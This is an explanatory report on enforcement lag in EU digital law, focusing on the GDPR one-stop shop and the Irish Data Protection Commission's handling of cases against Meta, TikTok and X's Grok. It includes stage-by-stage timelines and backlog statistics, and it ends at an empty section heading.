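# Enforcement lag in decentralised EU digital regulation and what it means for AI

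## What enforcement lag is and who enforces EU digital law

On 11 April 2025, Ireland's privacy regulator, the Data Protection Commission (DPC), opened an inquiry into whether the social media company X had broken EU law by using its European users' posts to train Grok, a group of AI models from the company xAI (Data Protection Commission, 2025). After several rounds of questions and answers, the DPC was still gathering information at the end of the year, according to its *Annual Report 2025*.

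Enforcement lag is the time between a breach of the law and a remedy that takes effect. It is a particular concern in EU digital law because the EU writes one set of rules for all 27 member states but leaves much of the enforcement to national authorities, an arrangement known as decentralised enforcement. A case may pass through several of these authorities, a European board and the courts of at least one country before a company has to change anything.

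### The stages of the lag

The lag can be written as a sum of seven stages:

*enforcement lag = detection + intake + investigation + cooperation + dispute + court review + compliance*

Detection runs from the start of the breach to the day an authority learns of it. Intake, when the authority sorts a complaint or tip, lasts until it opens a formal investigation, which Irish law calls an inquiry. During the investigation, the authority gathers facts and drafts a proposed outcome. If the case affects people in several countries, cooperation follows, and the authority in charge shows its draft to the other authorities concerned. If they object and the authorities cannot agree, the dispute goes to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where all the national authorities sit. Court review lasts from the authority's decision to the end of any appeal. Compliance lasts from then until the company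 has done what the decision requires.

Each stage begins when the previous one ends, so the total lag is the sum of their durations, with skipped stages counted as zero. In real cases, however, stages can overlap. If a company complies while its appeal is still running, for example, court review adds nothing to the lag.

One DPC case shows how long the stages of enforcement can take. In February 2025 TikTok discovered that some European users' data was stored on servers in China, although it had told the DPC during an earlier inquiry that it stored none there. It informed the DPC in April, so detection took at least two months, and longer if the storage began before TikTok noticed it. Intake lasted until 4 July, when the DPC opened a new inquiry. The investigation was still under way at the end of the year, after an inspection of TikTok's offices in November.

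A purely Irish case moved far more slowly. In October 2019 the DPC opened an inquiry into a ransomware attack on a hospital laboratory system in Tullamore. Its investigators finished their reports in March 2021. The DPC then took four years and nine months to send the health service a draft decision, in December 2025. No foreign authority took part in the case, so cooperation between countries cannot explain the delay.

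Enforcement lag also includes court review and compliance, which are easy to overlook because news coverage tends to stop when a fine is announced. Ireland's DPC cannot collect a fine until a court has confirmed it. Orders also take time to carry out. In June 2025 the DPC gave Ireland's Department of Social Protection nine months to stop processing facial templates for its public services card unless it could find a valid legal basis, and the department appealed.

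A breach may end long before the regulator rules on it. In the earlier TikTok inquiry, the DPC found that between July 2020 and December 2022 the company had failed to give users required information about transfers of their data to China. The decision came in April 2025, some 29 months after that breach ended. The remedy still came late for users, but the lag overstates how long they were uninformed.

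### Late rules and absent enforcement

Enforcement lag can occur only where there is a rule to enforce. If the legislature has not yet written one, or has left an outdated one in place, the delay is legislative lag, and regulators cannot shorten it by working faster. The European Commission (2012) gave outdated law as a reason for reforming data protection, because the directive then in force was 17 years old and dated from the infancy of the internet. The new law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), began to apply only in May 2018. More recently, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act two years after its adoption, partly to prohibit systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, a use that had spread in the meantime.

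When one law has a gap, regulators may still be able to act under another. In February 2026, five months before that amendment, the Data Protection Commission (2026) opened a second inquiry into X over sexualised images apparently made with Grok, on the ground that such images may involve the unlawful use of personal data.

Under-enforcement is a different failing, in which people break an existing rule and no authority acts. *Adtech and Real-Time Bidding under European Data Protection Law* (2025) treats online advertising as an example. In real-time bidding, advertisers compete in automated auctions to show a particular person an advertisement while a web page loads, and the auctions spread data about that person among many companies. The paper attributes the widespread breaches in this sector largely to an "enforcement deficit". Authorities have many other sectors to watch, many of them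 could not impose serious fines until the GDPR, and some of the companies are outside Europe.

For years, outsiders may be unable to tell a very slow case from one that was never opened. The difference matters when choosing a remedy, because more money and staff may be enough to get a neglected sector investigated but do not guarantee speed. *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (2026), a study of consent notices on European websites, concludes that enforcement can take years even where an authority has adequate resources, especially against a wealthy opponent. It also found large differences between countries, with Denmark, France and Austria consistently among the most compliant and Lithuania, Bulgaria and Slovenia at the lower end.

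### Control before and after the fact

A driving test is ex ante control because nobody may drive alone until an examiner has passed them. A speeding fine is ex post enforcement because the police act after the driver has broken the limit. A delay in testing burdens the learner, who must stay off the road, while a delay in catching a speeding driver puts other road users at risk.

Enforcement lag, as used here, applies to ex post enforcement, which is how the GDPR mostly works. A company may start using personal data without a licence, and an authority steps in if something appears to be wrong. The exception is that a company whose own assessment shows a high remaining risk must consult its data protection authority before it begins. Authorities receive very few requests for such consultations, according to interviews that the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) held in 2022 and 2023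 with 70 staff members of data protection authorities in all 27 member states.

Regulators can also apply pressure early without a formal power of approval. The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools and AI model* (4 December 2026) concerns several technology companies that had planned to train AI models on material from users' private messages. After weeks of talks, the companies committed not to. This was much quicker than an inquiry, but it depends on the companies keeping their commitment, and the DPC has reserved the right to take further action if they do not.

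### Four laws and their enforcers

The GDPR governs the use of personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person. An organisation needs a legal basis for using such data, must tell people how it uses their data, and must in many circumstances give them a copy or delete the data on request. Each country has a data protection authority (DPA) to enforce these duties. *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten* (2026) counts about 28 DPAs, each of which sets its own priorities within a budget from its national government. It also counts 4,206 enforcement decisions in the law's first five years.

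The Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online intermediaries, from hosting companies to marketplaces and social networks, including how they handle illegal content and present advertising. *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025) explains that the member state where a provider has its main establishment has exclusive power to supervise it, which prevents several countries from running conflicting investigations. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises the very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Fines can reach 6% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover.

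The Digital Markets Act (DMA) addresses the market power of "gatekeepers", a small group of companies, including Alphabet, Apple and Meta, whose platforms other businesses can hardly avoid if they want to reach customers. For instance, a gatekeeper may not rank its own products above competitors' products in its search results. The Commission is the sole enforcer. National competition authorities may investigate and assist, but they cannot decide cases.

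The AI Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans some practices, places duties on those who make or use "high-risk" systems, and requires transparency about certain others. It has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many kinds of task and serve as the basis of many products. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, describes a hybrid system of enforcement. Member states oversee AI systems, with notifying authorities responsible for the stage before sale and market surveillance authorities for checks afterwards, while the Commission's AI Office alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models. An amendment in July 2026, after the briefing was written, gave the AI Office more powers. Under the amended *Article 75* of the EU AI Act, it also has exclusive competence, with some exceptions, over systems that a company builds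 on its own general-purpose model and systems that form part of a very large platform or search engine. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital legislation, dates this competence from 2 August 2026.

| Law | What it regulates | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Use of personal data | National authorities |
| DSA | Online intermediaries and platforms | Both: national authorities for most providers, the Commission for very large platforms and search engines |
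| DMA | Conduct of gatekeeper companies | The Commission |
| AI Act | AI systems and general-purpose AI models | Both: national authorities for most AI systems, the Commission's AI Office for general-purpose models and some systems |

A single product, such as Grok, can fall under several of these arrangements at once. The DPC examines the use of personal data to train Grok. The Commission supervises X, a very large platform, under the DSA. Since August 2026, the AI Office has been responsible for Grok's compliance with the AI Act to the extent that the chatbot is part of X. Each body has its own procedure and timetable.

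### Why the EU relies on national authorities

Member states normally enforce EU law. The EU has few inspectors of its own, and the treaties leave it to the states to carry out EU law through their existing administrations. For example, under Article 55 of the *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), each national data protection authority exercises its powers on the territory of its own state.

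For data protection, there is also a constitutional reason not to leave enforcement to the Commission. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires an independent authority to supervise the use of personal data, and the Commission is a political body that proposes legislation. National authorities may not be independent either. A few of the officials who spoke to FRA saw a risk where a DPA's budget needs the approval of a ministry that runs large databases of personal data. The Charter would also allow a central regulator if it were independent, and the EU already has one for its own institutions, the European Data Protection Supervisor.

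Perhaps the most practical argument for national enforcement is that national regulators are closer to the people who complain. Much of a DPA's work is local and fairly small in scale. The DPC reports that most of its complaints about access to personal data, the largest category in 2025, stem from another dispute, such as a soured relationship with an employer or a disagreement over money. Its staff made 13 visits that year to organisations that had ignored a complaint or a request, including restaurants, a solicitor's office and a doctor's surgery. A regulator in Brussels would probably add little to such cases, and it would have to handle them in 24 languages.

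The argument is weaker when a complaint concerns a service that hundreds of millions of Europeans use. In *Is Centralised General Data Protection Regulation Enforcement a Constitutional Necessity?*, Brito Bastos and Pałka (2023) distinguish such cases, which they call cases "of common European concern", from ordinary cross-border ones. They propose a Union supervisory authority for the former and would leave the rest to the national bodies.

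### What the one-stop shop was meant to achieve

The GDPR introduced the one-stop shop to handle cross-border cases. Before that, under the 1995 directive, national laws differed, and a company active across the EU could face proceedings in one country after another. In May 2017, for example, the French authority sanctioned Facebook under the French data protection act. The differences also let governments compete for companies. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) describes countries that courted large technology companies with favourable tax schemes and signals of weak enforcement.

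Under the one-stop shop, the DPA of the country where a company has its main EU establishment becomes the lead authority and takes the decisions on the company's cross-border use of data. Other DPAs whose residents the case affects, called concerned authorities, take part through the lead authority. The company faces one investigation and one decision instead of up to 27, and less risk that two regulators will make incompatible demands.

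According to a European Parliament document (2012) on the original proposal, the one-stop shop was also meant to help citizens by letting them always turn to their national authority. Someone in Portugal can therefore complain about a company in Ireland in Lisbon, in Portuguese. Under Recital 125 of the GDPR, reproduced in ISW Legal's *GDPR Recitals*, the authority that received the complaint adopts any decision to reject it, so that the complainant can challenge the rejection in a court at home.

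These two benefits are in tension. The Portuguese complainant deals with an authority that cannot decide the case against the company, and Portuguese voters and courts have no hold over the authority that can. The company, however, influences who its regulator will be when it chooses where to put its European headquarters. Many of the largest American technology companies chose Ireland, so some commentators speak of an "Ireland loophole", according to the paper on real-time bidding. A rule intended partly to stop states from competing to be lenient thus made users across the EU depend on the speed of one national authority.

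## How a cross-border data protection case reaches a decision

Articles 56, 60 and 65 of the GDPR set out how a complaint made in Lisbon can lead to a decision against a company in Dublin. Several steps have time limits counted in weeks, but the investigation, usually the longest step, has no time limit.

### From the complaint to the draft decision

People can complain to the authority of the country where they live or work, or where they think the breach happened. That authority first checks whether the case is cross-border. According to the EDPB's *How does cross-border cooperation work under the GDPR?*, a case is cross-border if the processing takes place in more than one country, or if it substantially affects or is likely to substantially affect people in more than one country. If so, the authority identifies the lead authority and passes the complaint on. The GDPR sets no deadline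 for this transfer.

Under Article 56(2), a local authority can handle a complaint about an international company if the complaint concerns only an establishment in that authority's country or substantially affects only people there. It must tell the lead authority without delay, and the lead then has three weeks to decide whether to take the case over.

Complainants still deal with their local authority. They can go to court if they hear nothing for three months about the progress or outcome of their complaint, but the authority can meet that deadline by writing to say that the investigation is continuing.

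The lead authority then investigates. It can ask the other authorities for help or carry out joint operations with them, and it must send them relevant information. Under Article 60(3), it must also submit a draft decision to the concerned authorities "without delay". The GDPR does not define that phrase in weeks or months, and it sets no automatic consequence for a late draft. An authority that thinks its residents cannot wait has to use the separate urgency procedure in Article 66.

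National law determines most of what happens in the meantime. In Ireland, a large inquiry goes through two rounds of drafting before any other authority receives a draft decision. An investigator drafts a report, receives comments from the company and the complainant, and finishes it. A separate decision-maker then writes a preliminary draft decision, receives another round of comments from the parties, and prepares the draft for the other authorities.

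### From the draft to the final decision

The concerned authorities have four weeks to object to the draft. Silence counts as agreement, so if nobody objects, the draft binds them all and the lead authority can adopt it. If someone does object, the lead authority can accept the objection and circulate a revised draft, and the others then have two weeks to object again. If it does not intend to follow the objection and the authorities cannot agree, it must refer the case to the EDPB (EDPB, 2020).

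The EDPB has one month to adopt a binding decision by a two-thirds majority of its members, or two if the matter is complex. If it has not decided after two months, it has two more weeks to do so by a simple majority, according to a later version of the same answers by the EDPB (2021). The chair's vote breaks a tie. None of the authorities involved may decide the disputed matter during these periods.

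The EDPB addresses its decision to the authorities. The lead authority must turn it into a decision against the company within one month of the EDPB's notification. The lead authority then notifies the company, and the authority that received the complaint informs the complainant.

Taken at their maximum, with one round of revision, the limits after the draft add up as follows:

*4 weeks + 2 weeks + 1 month + 1 month + 2 weeks + 1 month ≈ 5 months*

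Most of a four-year case must therefore fall outside these limits. The investigation may account for much of that time, but delay can also arise later, because no rule limits how long the lead authority may take to decide whether to follow the objections it has received. It can negotiate with the objectors and revise its draft more than once.

A French case against the hotel group Accor illustrates the gap. According to the law firm DAC Beachcroft, France's data protection authority circulated a first draft decision in December 2019. Several authorities objected, and the French authority amended the draft several times. In January 2022 it announced that it would not follow the last remaining objector, Poland. The EDPB received the case on 22 February 2022, about 26 months after the first draft. By then the authorities disagreed only about the size of the fine.

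The EDPB's own time limit also excludes the time spent checking the file and adding missing documents. Under its rules of procedure, the first month begins only once the file is complete.

A regulation the EU adopted in 2025 adds deadlines to the procedure. It also clarifies how authorities sort complaints. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's online law database, the authority that receives a complaint should reach a preliminary conclusion on which authority is the lead.

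### What counts as an objection

An authority that disagrees with a draft decision can block it only with a "relevant and reasoned" objection, as defined in Article 4(24) of the GDPR. The objection must concern whether the company broke the GDPR or whether the lead authority's planned action against the company complies with it. The objection must also clearly show how significant a risk the draft poses to people's fundamental rights or, where applicable, to the free flow of personal data within the EU.

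If a lead authority proposes a fine of €1 million for a very large company, another authority that only calls the fine too low has probably not met the test. It would have to explain why the fine would not deter the company, and what that would mean for the people whose data the company uses.

A lead authority that believes an objection fails the test must still refer the case to the EDPB, which decides whether the objection qualifies before it turns to the merits. Otherwise, a lead authority could avoid any dispute by declaring the objections irrelevant. The EDPB's guidelines on Article 65 (2023) describe the mechanism's purpose as resolving conflicting views on the merits of a case, in particular on whether there is an infringement.

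Authorities often disagree about the company's legal basis for using the data, the size of the fine and the scope of the investigation. All three disputes arose in a group of cases that began on the first day the GDPR applied.

### The complaints against Facebook and Instagram

On 25 May 2018 the Austrian privacy non-profit noyb filed complaints about Facebook for a user in Austria, Instagram for a user in Belgium and WhatsApp for a user in Germany. All three services belong to the company now called Meta, which has its European headquarters in Dublin, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) became the lead authority.

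The Facebook complaint concerned new terms of service. In April 2018 Facebook asked existing users to accept them or stop using the service, and those who refused could delete their accounts. The complainant called this "forced consent". She also argued that Facebook had listed every legal basis in the GDPR without telling users which one it relied on for each use of their data.

The legal basis for using personal data affects how much control users have. Someone who has consented to the use of their data can later withdraw that consent. A company can also use data without consent if it needs the data to perform a contract with the person, as a shop needs an address to deliver a parcel. The person then has no consent to withdraw. Facebook treated acceptance of its terms as a contract, and personalised advertising as part of the service it had agreed to provide.

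The Data Protection Commission's *Schedule* (2021), an annex to its draft decision, gives the dates up to the draft, and the General Court's *Lisa Ballmann v European Data Protection Board* (2025), a judgment in a related case, gives the later ones. Together they account for every day between the Facebook complaint and the final decision:

| Stage | Dates | Days | Months | Limit in the GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
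| Transfer from Austria to Ireland | 25 May to 30 May 2018 | 5 | 0.2 | None |
| Intake by the DPC | 30 May to 20 August 2018 | 82 | 2.7 | None |
| Investigation, up to the draft decision | 20 August 2018 to 6 October 2021 | 1,143 | 37.5 | "Without delay" |
| Objections and talks between authorities | 6 October 2021 to 25 July 2022 | 292 | 9.6 | Four weeks for objections, none for the talks |
| EDPB | 25 July to 5 December 2022 | 133 | 4.4 | One month from a complete file, at most two and a half |
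| Final decision | 5 December to 31 December 2022 | 26 | 0.9 | One month |
| Total | 25 May 2018 to 31 December 2022 | 1,681 | 55.2 | |

The Instagram complaint has the same start date, and the Data Protection Commission's *Inquiry into Meta Platforms Ireland Limited* (2022) gives 31 December 2022 as the date of both decisions, so that case also took four years and seven months.

In the Facebook case, the investigation took 68% of the total of 1,681 days. Deadlines covered only 187 days, or about 11%, even counting the whole EDPB stage, the four weeks for objections and the 26 days before the final decision.

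Collecting evidence does not explain the length of the investigation. In its final decision, the Data Protection Commission (2022) called the essential facts "simple and not in dispute" and wrote that only their legal assessment needed deciding. An early exchange about procedure lasted about three months. In November 2018 the investigator sent noyb his view of what the complaint covered. Noyb rejected it and accused the DPC of delay and bias, which the investigator denied. He then sent his view to Facebook, which asked him to disregard anything in its earlier submission that fell outside that scope and got an extra week for its next one.

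The parties spent most of the investigation waiting for the DPC. Noyb sent the last comments on the investigator's draft report in September 2019, and the final report came seven months later, in April 2020. The preliminary draft decision took another 13 months, until May 2021. The parties commented within five weeks, and the DPC then took almost four months to send its draft to the other authorities. These three waits total 731 days, during which the DPC's chronology lists no submission from either side.

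The DPC worked faster under a deadline. After the EDPB's decision, it amended its draft and invited Facebook to comment. Facebook sent its comments with a letter dated 19 December 2022, and the DPC adopted its final decision 12 days later. The comparison with its earlier pace is imperfect because the EDPB had already settled the main questions, leaving the DPC little to decide, although it still had to answer arguments on points such as the compliance period and the seriousness of the breach.

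### How the authorities disagreed

The DPC's draft was fairly favourable to Facebook. It proposed to find that the company had failed to tell users clearly which legal basis it relied on, but it accepted that Facebook could rely on its contract with users for personalised advertising, which the DPC considered a core element of the service. The draft proposed a fine of between €28 million and €36 million, according to the law firm Hunton's summary, *Irish DPC Draft Decision Permits Facebook to Rely on Contractual Necessity*.

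The EDPB overruled the DPC on the legal basis. It reasoned that people use Facebook mainly to communicate with others, and that they could not opt out of advertising that Facebook had made part of the contract. Relying on the contract therefore deprived them of rights that another legal basis would have given them, such as the right to withdraw consent. The EDPB also agreed with Italy's objection that Facebook had left its users "in the dark", and it told the DPC to find a breach of the GDPR's fairness principle.

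Germany, France, the Netherlands, Norway and Poland objected to the proposed fine. Some of their objections were narrow. Germany suggested that the DPC had undercounted the people affected in its draft, and pointed to a Meta press release reporting 3.30 billion users across its "family" of apps, compared with 2.80 billion for Facebook. The DPC replied that the larger figure included WhatsApp and Instagram users, and the EDPB agreed. Poland argued that the DPC should not have treated Facebook's willingness to change its practices as a reason to lower the fine. The EDPB accepted this argument because an intention to comply does not in itself reduce the harm to users.

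SCL's *Irish Data Protection Commission fines Meta Ireland nearly €400 million* (2023) reported final fines of €210 million for Facebook, almost six times the top of the range in the draft, and €180 million for Instagram. The DPC also ordered Facebook to bring its advertising and its information for users into compliance within three months. Facebook asked for a later start and for the two compliance periods to run one after the other. The DPC refused, partly because Facebook had known since the October 2021 draft that it would probably have to improve the information it gave users.

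The objections led to a stricter outcome, but they meant that some 14 months passed between the draft and the binding decision. Without them, the DPC could have adopted its draft in late 2021, but that decision would have left Facebook's use of the contract for advertising in place. The delay still affected users because, according to the final decision, Facebook had been using their data for advertising without a valid legal basis since 25 May 2018 and was still doing so when the DPC ruled.

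After a disagreement with the DPC about the confidentiality of documents, the complainant was no longer involved in the procedure, and unlike Meta she could not comment on the objections. The EDPB told noyb that she had no right to be heard because its decision was not likely to affect her adversely. In July 2025 the EU's General Court set aside the EDPB's refusal to give her access to its file, according to FRA's *CJEU Case T-183/23 / Judgment*. In February 2026 the EU's highest court ruled that companies can challenge the EDPB's binding decisions directly, as eucrim's *CJEU Opens Door to Direct Challenges against EDPB Decisions* reports.

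### Who decides the scope of an investigation

The dispute over scope continued after the decisions. Noyb's complaints had alleged breaches of Article 9 of the GDPR, which gives extra protection to sensitive data, such as data revealing a person's political opinions, health or sexual orientation. Some authorities objected that the DPC should have examined whether and how Meta used such data. The EDPB agreed that the DPC's investigations had been too narrow. In its decisions of 5 December 2022, it told the DPC to adopt final decisions on the matters it had already examined, then investigate the use of sensitive data and issue new draft decisions.

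When the DPC announced its decisions on Facebook and Instagram on 4 January 2023, it also said it would go to court to challenge the EDPB's order for new investigations, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Meta fined €390 million over GDPR breaches* (2023). It argued that the EDPB could not direct a national authority to carry out an "open-ended and speculative investigation" (quoted in McCormack and Glover, *Authority of European Data Protection Board to order new investigations clarified*, 2025). In the DPC's view, the EDPB's role is to settle disagreements about what a lead authority has put in its draft, and an order to investigate something else would make the EDPB the supervisor of an authority that EU law requires to be independent.

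The DPC filed three actions in February 2023 over the decisions on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. The General Court dismissed them in a single judgment on 29 January 2025, *Data Protection Commission v European Data Protection Board* (2025). The court started from the text of the GDPR, under which a binding decision must deal with all the matters raised in relevant and reasoned objections. An objection can concern a missing or inadequate analysis if the gap makes it impossible to tell whether the company broke the law. If the file does not contain enough to fill the gap, the EDPB must be able to order more investigation.

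The court also rejected the DPC's argument that the procedure runs in one direction, from investigation to draft to dispute. According to the summary by the Court of Justice of the European Union, the court held that a case can return to an earlier stage or remain at the same one for a time. It also held that an authority must choose an appropriate scope for its analysis in light of the complaint and other relevant factors, so the wording of the complaint does not fix the limits.

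Under the judgment, the EDPB can use this power only where it has clearly identified a shortcoming in the lead authority's analysis that may have significant consequences. The authorities that make up the EDPB must assess the matter collectively, and the EU courts can review the order. The lead authority remains free to decide which of its tasks take priority.

*General Court Upholds Broader Role for EDPB in OSS System*, an analysis by the Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald, criticised the court for reasoning that the EDPB has the power because nothing in the GDPR expressly excludes it. This is a serious objection, because EU bodies normally have only the powers that the law gives them. But the court's reading also has a practical argument in its favour. If the lead authority alone decided what to investigate, it could keep an awkward question out of the case by never examining it, and the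 other authorities could object only to its answers on the questions it chose.

The judgment settles that a lead authority that investigates narrowly can still face objections about what it left out. It does less to speed up enforcement, because while the matters already investigated go to a final decision within the one-month limit, the new investigation returns to the stage where the GDPR sets no fixed deadline. In the Meta cases, the court proceedings alone lasted almost two years, and they ended six years and eight months after noyb filed the complaints about Facebook and Instagram.

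Lead authorities could respond by choosing a broader scope at the start, which would lengthen the first investigation but make a second less likely. McCann FitzGerald points out that, under the EDPB's guidelines on objections, the EDPB can order an investigation into new matters if the case began with a complaint, but not if the lead authority opened it on its own initiative. The judgment did not address that distinction. If the EDPB keeps to it, a lead authority that wants to control the scope of a case has a reason to open the inquiry itself before it has to act on a complaint.

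## How long cases take and how much this varies

The complaints about Facebook and Instagram each took four years and seven months to reach a decision. Most cross-border complaints to the DPC end sooner, usually in a settlement and often after a little more than a year. The formal inquiries that can lead to fines and orders take far longer. At its 2025 pace, the DPC would need more than seven years to finish its open cross-border inquiries.

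### Complaints to the Irish regulator

Between May 2018 and the end of 2025, the Data Protection Commission (DPC) received 1,927 valid cross-border complaints as lead authority, two-thirds of them through authorities in other countries. It reports that it had concluded 1,519 (79%) of these complaints, which left 408 open. The DPC calls a complaint valid once it has checked, among other things, that the problem concerns data protection and that the file is complete.

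In 2025 it received 315 valid complaints of this kind and concluded 208. It closed 163 of those by amicable resolution, a settlement without any finding on whether the company broke the law, and only six by decision. In four of the six decisions it reprimanded a company, for example Yahoo, which had not explained clearly enough that it deletes inactive email accounts. In the other two the regulator found no breach, and it imposed no fine in any of the six.

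A simple way to gauge the backlog is to ask how long the regulator would need to clear it at its current pace:

*clearance time = open cases ÷ cases closed per year*

The DPC closed 208 cross-border complaints in 2025, and at that rate it would take about two years to clear its backlog of 408. At the 2024 rate of 145 closures a year, it would take 2.8 years. If closures rose by another 43%, as they did in 2025, it would take 1.4 years.

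The DPC closed more complaints in 2025 than in 2024, but its backlog still grew by 107, or more than a third, because new ones arrived faster than it closed them. The backlog had been fairly steady in earlier years, with 335 open complaints at the end of 2021, 318 in April 2023, 292 in September 2023 and about 301 at the end of 2024 (calculated from the 2025 figures). New cases of every kind rose by 45% in 2025, and the DPC reports that many people used AI tools to prepare their complaints, which added to the volume and complexity of the paperwork.

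### Inquiries

The DPC had 87 inquiries open at the end of 2025, 53 of them cross-border. It issued ten final decisions that year. Seven went through the cooperation procedure with other authorities, and three concerned Irish public bodies.

| Type of case | Open at end of 2025 | Closed in 2025 | Clearance time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-border complaints | 408 | 208 | 2.0 years |
| Cross-border inquiries | 53 | 7 | 7.6 years |
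| Domestic inquiries | 34 | 3 | 11.3 years |

These estimates assume that the DPC keeps up its 2025 pace and that the open cases need about as much work as the closed ones. The second assumption is doubtful for cross-border inquiries. Six of the seven decisions were on the individual complaints described above, and only the €530 million TikTok decision came from a large-scale inquiry. The open inquiries include those into Grok's training data and TikTok's servers in China, which are much bigger than a dispute over one person's email account. The 7.6-year estimate also counts all seven decisions as completed inquiries, although the DPC describes some of them simply as complaints. Both points suggest that the estimate is too low.

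The DPC issued 92 provisional decisions in 2025, 88 of them in the cooperation procedure, and each gave the organisation a chance to respond to the proposed findings. The 88 cannot each have ended a separate inquiry, because the 53 open inquiries and seven decided cases add up to only 60. The figure is therefore not evidence that the cross-border backlog will disappear within months. Either some inquiries produced more than one provisional decision, or many of the 88 came from complaints that never became inquiries. The second explanation is plausible, since a change in Irish law now lets the DPC issue reprimands while handling ordinary complaints.

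A case can also continue long after the regulator issues a preliminary draft. In the Facebook case, 19 months passed between the preliminary draft and the final decision. In another case, a user asked Meta in 2018 for data that its automated download tools did not provide. The DPC issued a preliminary draft in October 2025, and in December Meta went to court to challenge it.

The 88 provisional decisions probably mean that more final decisions will follow in the next year or two, mostly in small cases, but they do not yet show that large inquiries are moving faster. In September 2026 the DPC fined Google more than €400 million over complaints going back to 2018 (The Irish Times, *Google fine of more than €400m a win for data protection watchdogs*, 2026). That fine accounts for nearly all of the rise in the DPC's total fines since the end of 2025, from €4.04 billion to about €4.5 billion,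 of which companies had paid barely €20 million (The Irish Times, *Why it may take years for Google to pay*, 2026).

Other domestic cases besides the Tullamore hospital one were also slow. The University of Limerick notified the DPC of 12 data breaches between November 2018 and January 2020, several of them caused by phishing emails. The DPC issued its decision in December 2025, almost six years after the last notification, and fined the university €98,000. In June 2025 it fined Dublin's education and training board €125,000 over a breach that the board had known about since 2018.

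### What the critics counted

The best-known figure about Irish enforcement comes from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights organisation in Dublin. Ryan and Toner (2021), in *Europe's enforcement paralysis*, reported for the ICCL that 98% of the major EU cases referred to Ireland remained unresolved. They took the 164 cross-border cases for which the DPC was lead authority in May 2021 and subtracted the draft decisions it had sent to other authorities:

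*(164 − 4) ÷ 164 ≈ 98%*

In March 2022 the Data Protection Commission replied with its own statistics and called the information behind the public criticism "incomplete and lacking context". By the end of 2021 it had received 969 valid complaints as lead authority and concluded 634, or 65%. Of those 634, it had settled 544, and complainants had stopped pursuing another 82.

Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things. Under Irish law, a complainant who accepts a settlement withdraws the complaint, so at that time the DPC sent no draft decision to the other authorities. The ICCL's method therefore counts a settled complaint as unresolved. The two sides also counted in different units, because one "case" in the authorities' shared information system can contain many complaints. The 98% figure greatly exaggerates how many complainants were still waiting for an outcome. But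 the four drafts in three years are good evidence that authorities in other countries rarely had a chance to object to what Ireland proposed.

Two years later, Ryan (2023), in *5 years*, found from the DPC's own statistics that it had settled 83% of cross-border complaints. He also calculated that the EDPB had overruled 75% of the DPC's decisions in EU cases. Only one other country had ever been overruled, and only once. The 75% excludes settlements and represents six of eight decisions, so one more or one fewer overruled decision would change it by about 12 percentage points. Those six are less than 3% of the 221 cases in which the DPC had completed the cooperation procedure by April 2023. Most of the 221 were settlements, though, and other authorities have little reason to object when the complainant has already agreed, so the lower percentage is weak evidence of how the DPC handles disputed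 cases.

The EDPB seems to have stopped overruling national authorities, at least for now. According to an article on the legal news site Mondaq, the EDPB adopted no binding decisions in 2024 or 2025, which it sees as a sign that national authorities now agree more easily.

noyb (2023) used a broader measure. It counted 19,581 complaints to the DPC in the GDPR's first five years and 37 formal decisions, only eight of which followed from a complaint. That gives 0.04%, but most of the 19,581 came from within Ireland, and many people who complain about a missing reply to an access request want the reply and not a ruling.

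More seriously, Noyb alleges that the DPC closes complaints as settled without the complainant's consent, citing emails it has received from complainants. The DPC says that nobody has to accept a settlement and that it prepares a draft decision if the complainant refuses. The emails are evidence that some people felt bypassed, but they cannot show how often this happens.

### What averages leave out

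In about May 2024, noyb also reported that its closed complaints to the DPC had taken one year and four months on average, while its pending ones had been open for an average of two years and 11 months. The gap arises partly because easy cases close first. An average of closed cases leaves out the oldest open ones, which are often the most important.

Suppose a regulator receives ten complaints on the same day, settles nine after one year, and settles the tenth after eight. For the seven years in between, the average duration of its closed cases is one year. When the tenth closes, the average rises to 1.7 years, so closing its oldest case makes the regulator look slower. The average age of pending cases understates how long those cases will take, because they are still running, but overstates how long a new complaint is likely to take, because slow cases accumulate among the pending ones.

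It is better to follow all the complaints received in one year and see how many the regulator has concluded by a given date. The Data Protection Commission (DPC) has published figures that allow this. The table combines its March 2022 report with two updates, one to April 2023 and the other its *One-Stop-Shop Cross-Border Complaints Statistics Report to September 2023* (2023).

| Year received | Concluded by end of 2021 | Concluded by April 2023 | Concluded by September 2023 |
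|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 (from May) | 82% | 92% | 92% |
| 2019 | 75% | 89% | 91% |
| 2020 | 61% | 80% | 84% |
| 2021 | 20% | 73% | 83% |
| 2022 | – | 25% | 59% |

By September 2023, the DPC had concluded 59% of the complaints from 2022, which were about 15 months old on average if they arrived evenly over the year. A typical complaint therefore took roughly a year or slightly more. But about 8% of the complaints from 2018, some 12 in all, were still open after about five years, and that share did not change between April and September 2023. The DPC explains that many of the oldest complaints have to wait for an inquiry to finish. In September 2023, 26% of all open complaints were waiting for one.

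The table may also leave out some complaints. The DPC counted 121 valid complaints for 2021 in its first report but 267 in its April 2023 update. This is probably because it adds a complaint to the statistics only after checking that it is valid, and it had not finished checking many of the 2021 complaints by the end of that year. A complaint still being checked would therefore appear in neither the backlog nor the conclusion rate. The 408 complaints open at the end of 2025 may be an undercount for the same reason.

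Settlements shorten these durations because they are usually quicker than decisions. A settlement can be a full remedy for someone who only wants a copy of their data, but it is a much weaker one if the same company keeps causing the same complaint. Up to April 2023, ten companies accounted for 87% of the cross-border complaints to the DPC, with Meta's Facebook and Instagram business accounting for 34%. Ryan argues that settling with repeat offenders, or on matters likely to affect many people, contravenes the EDPB's guidelines. Even if such settlements are allowed, they do not end the enforcement lag for other users if the company's practice stays the same.

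### How other countries compare

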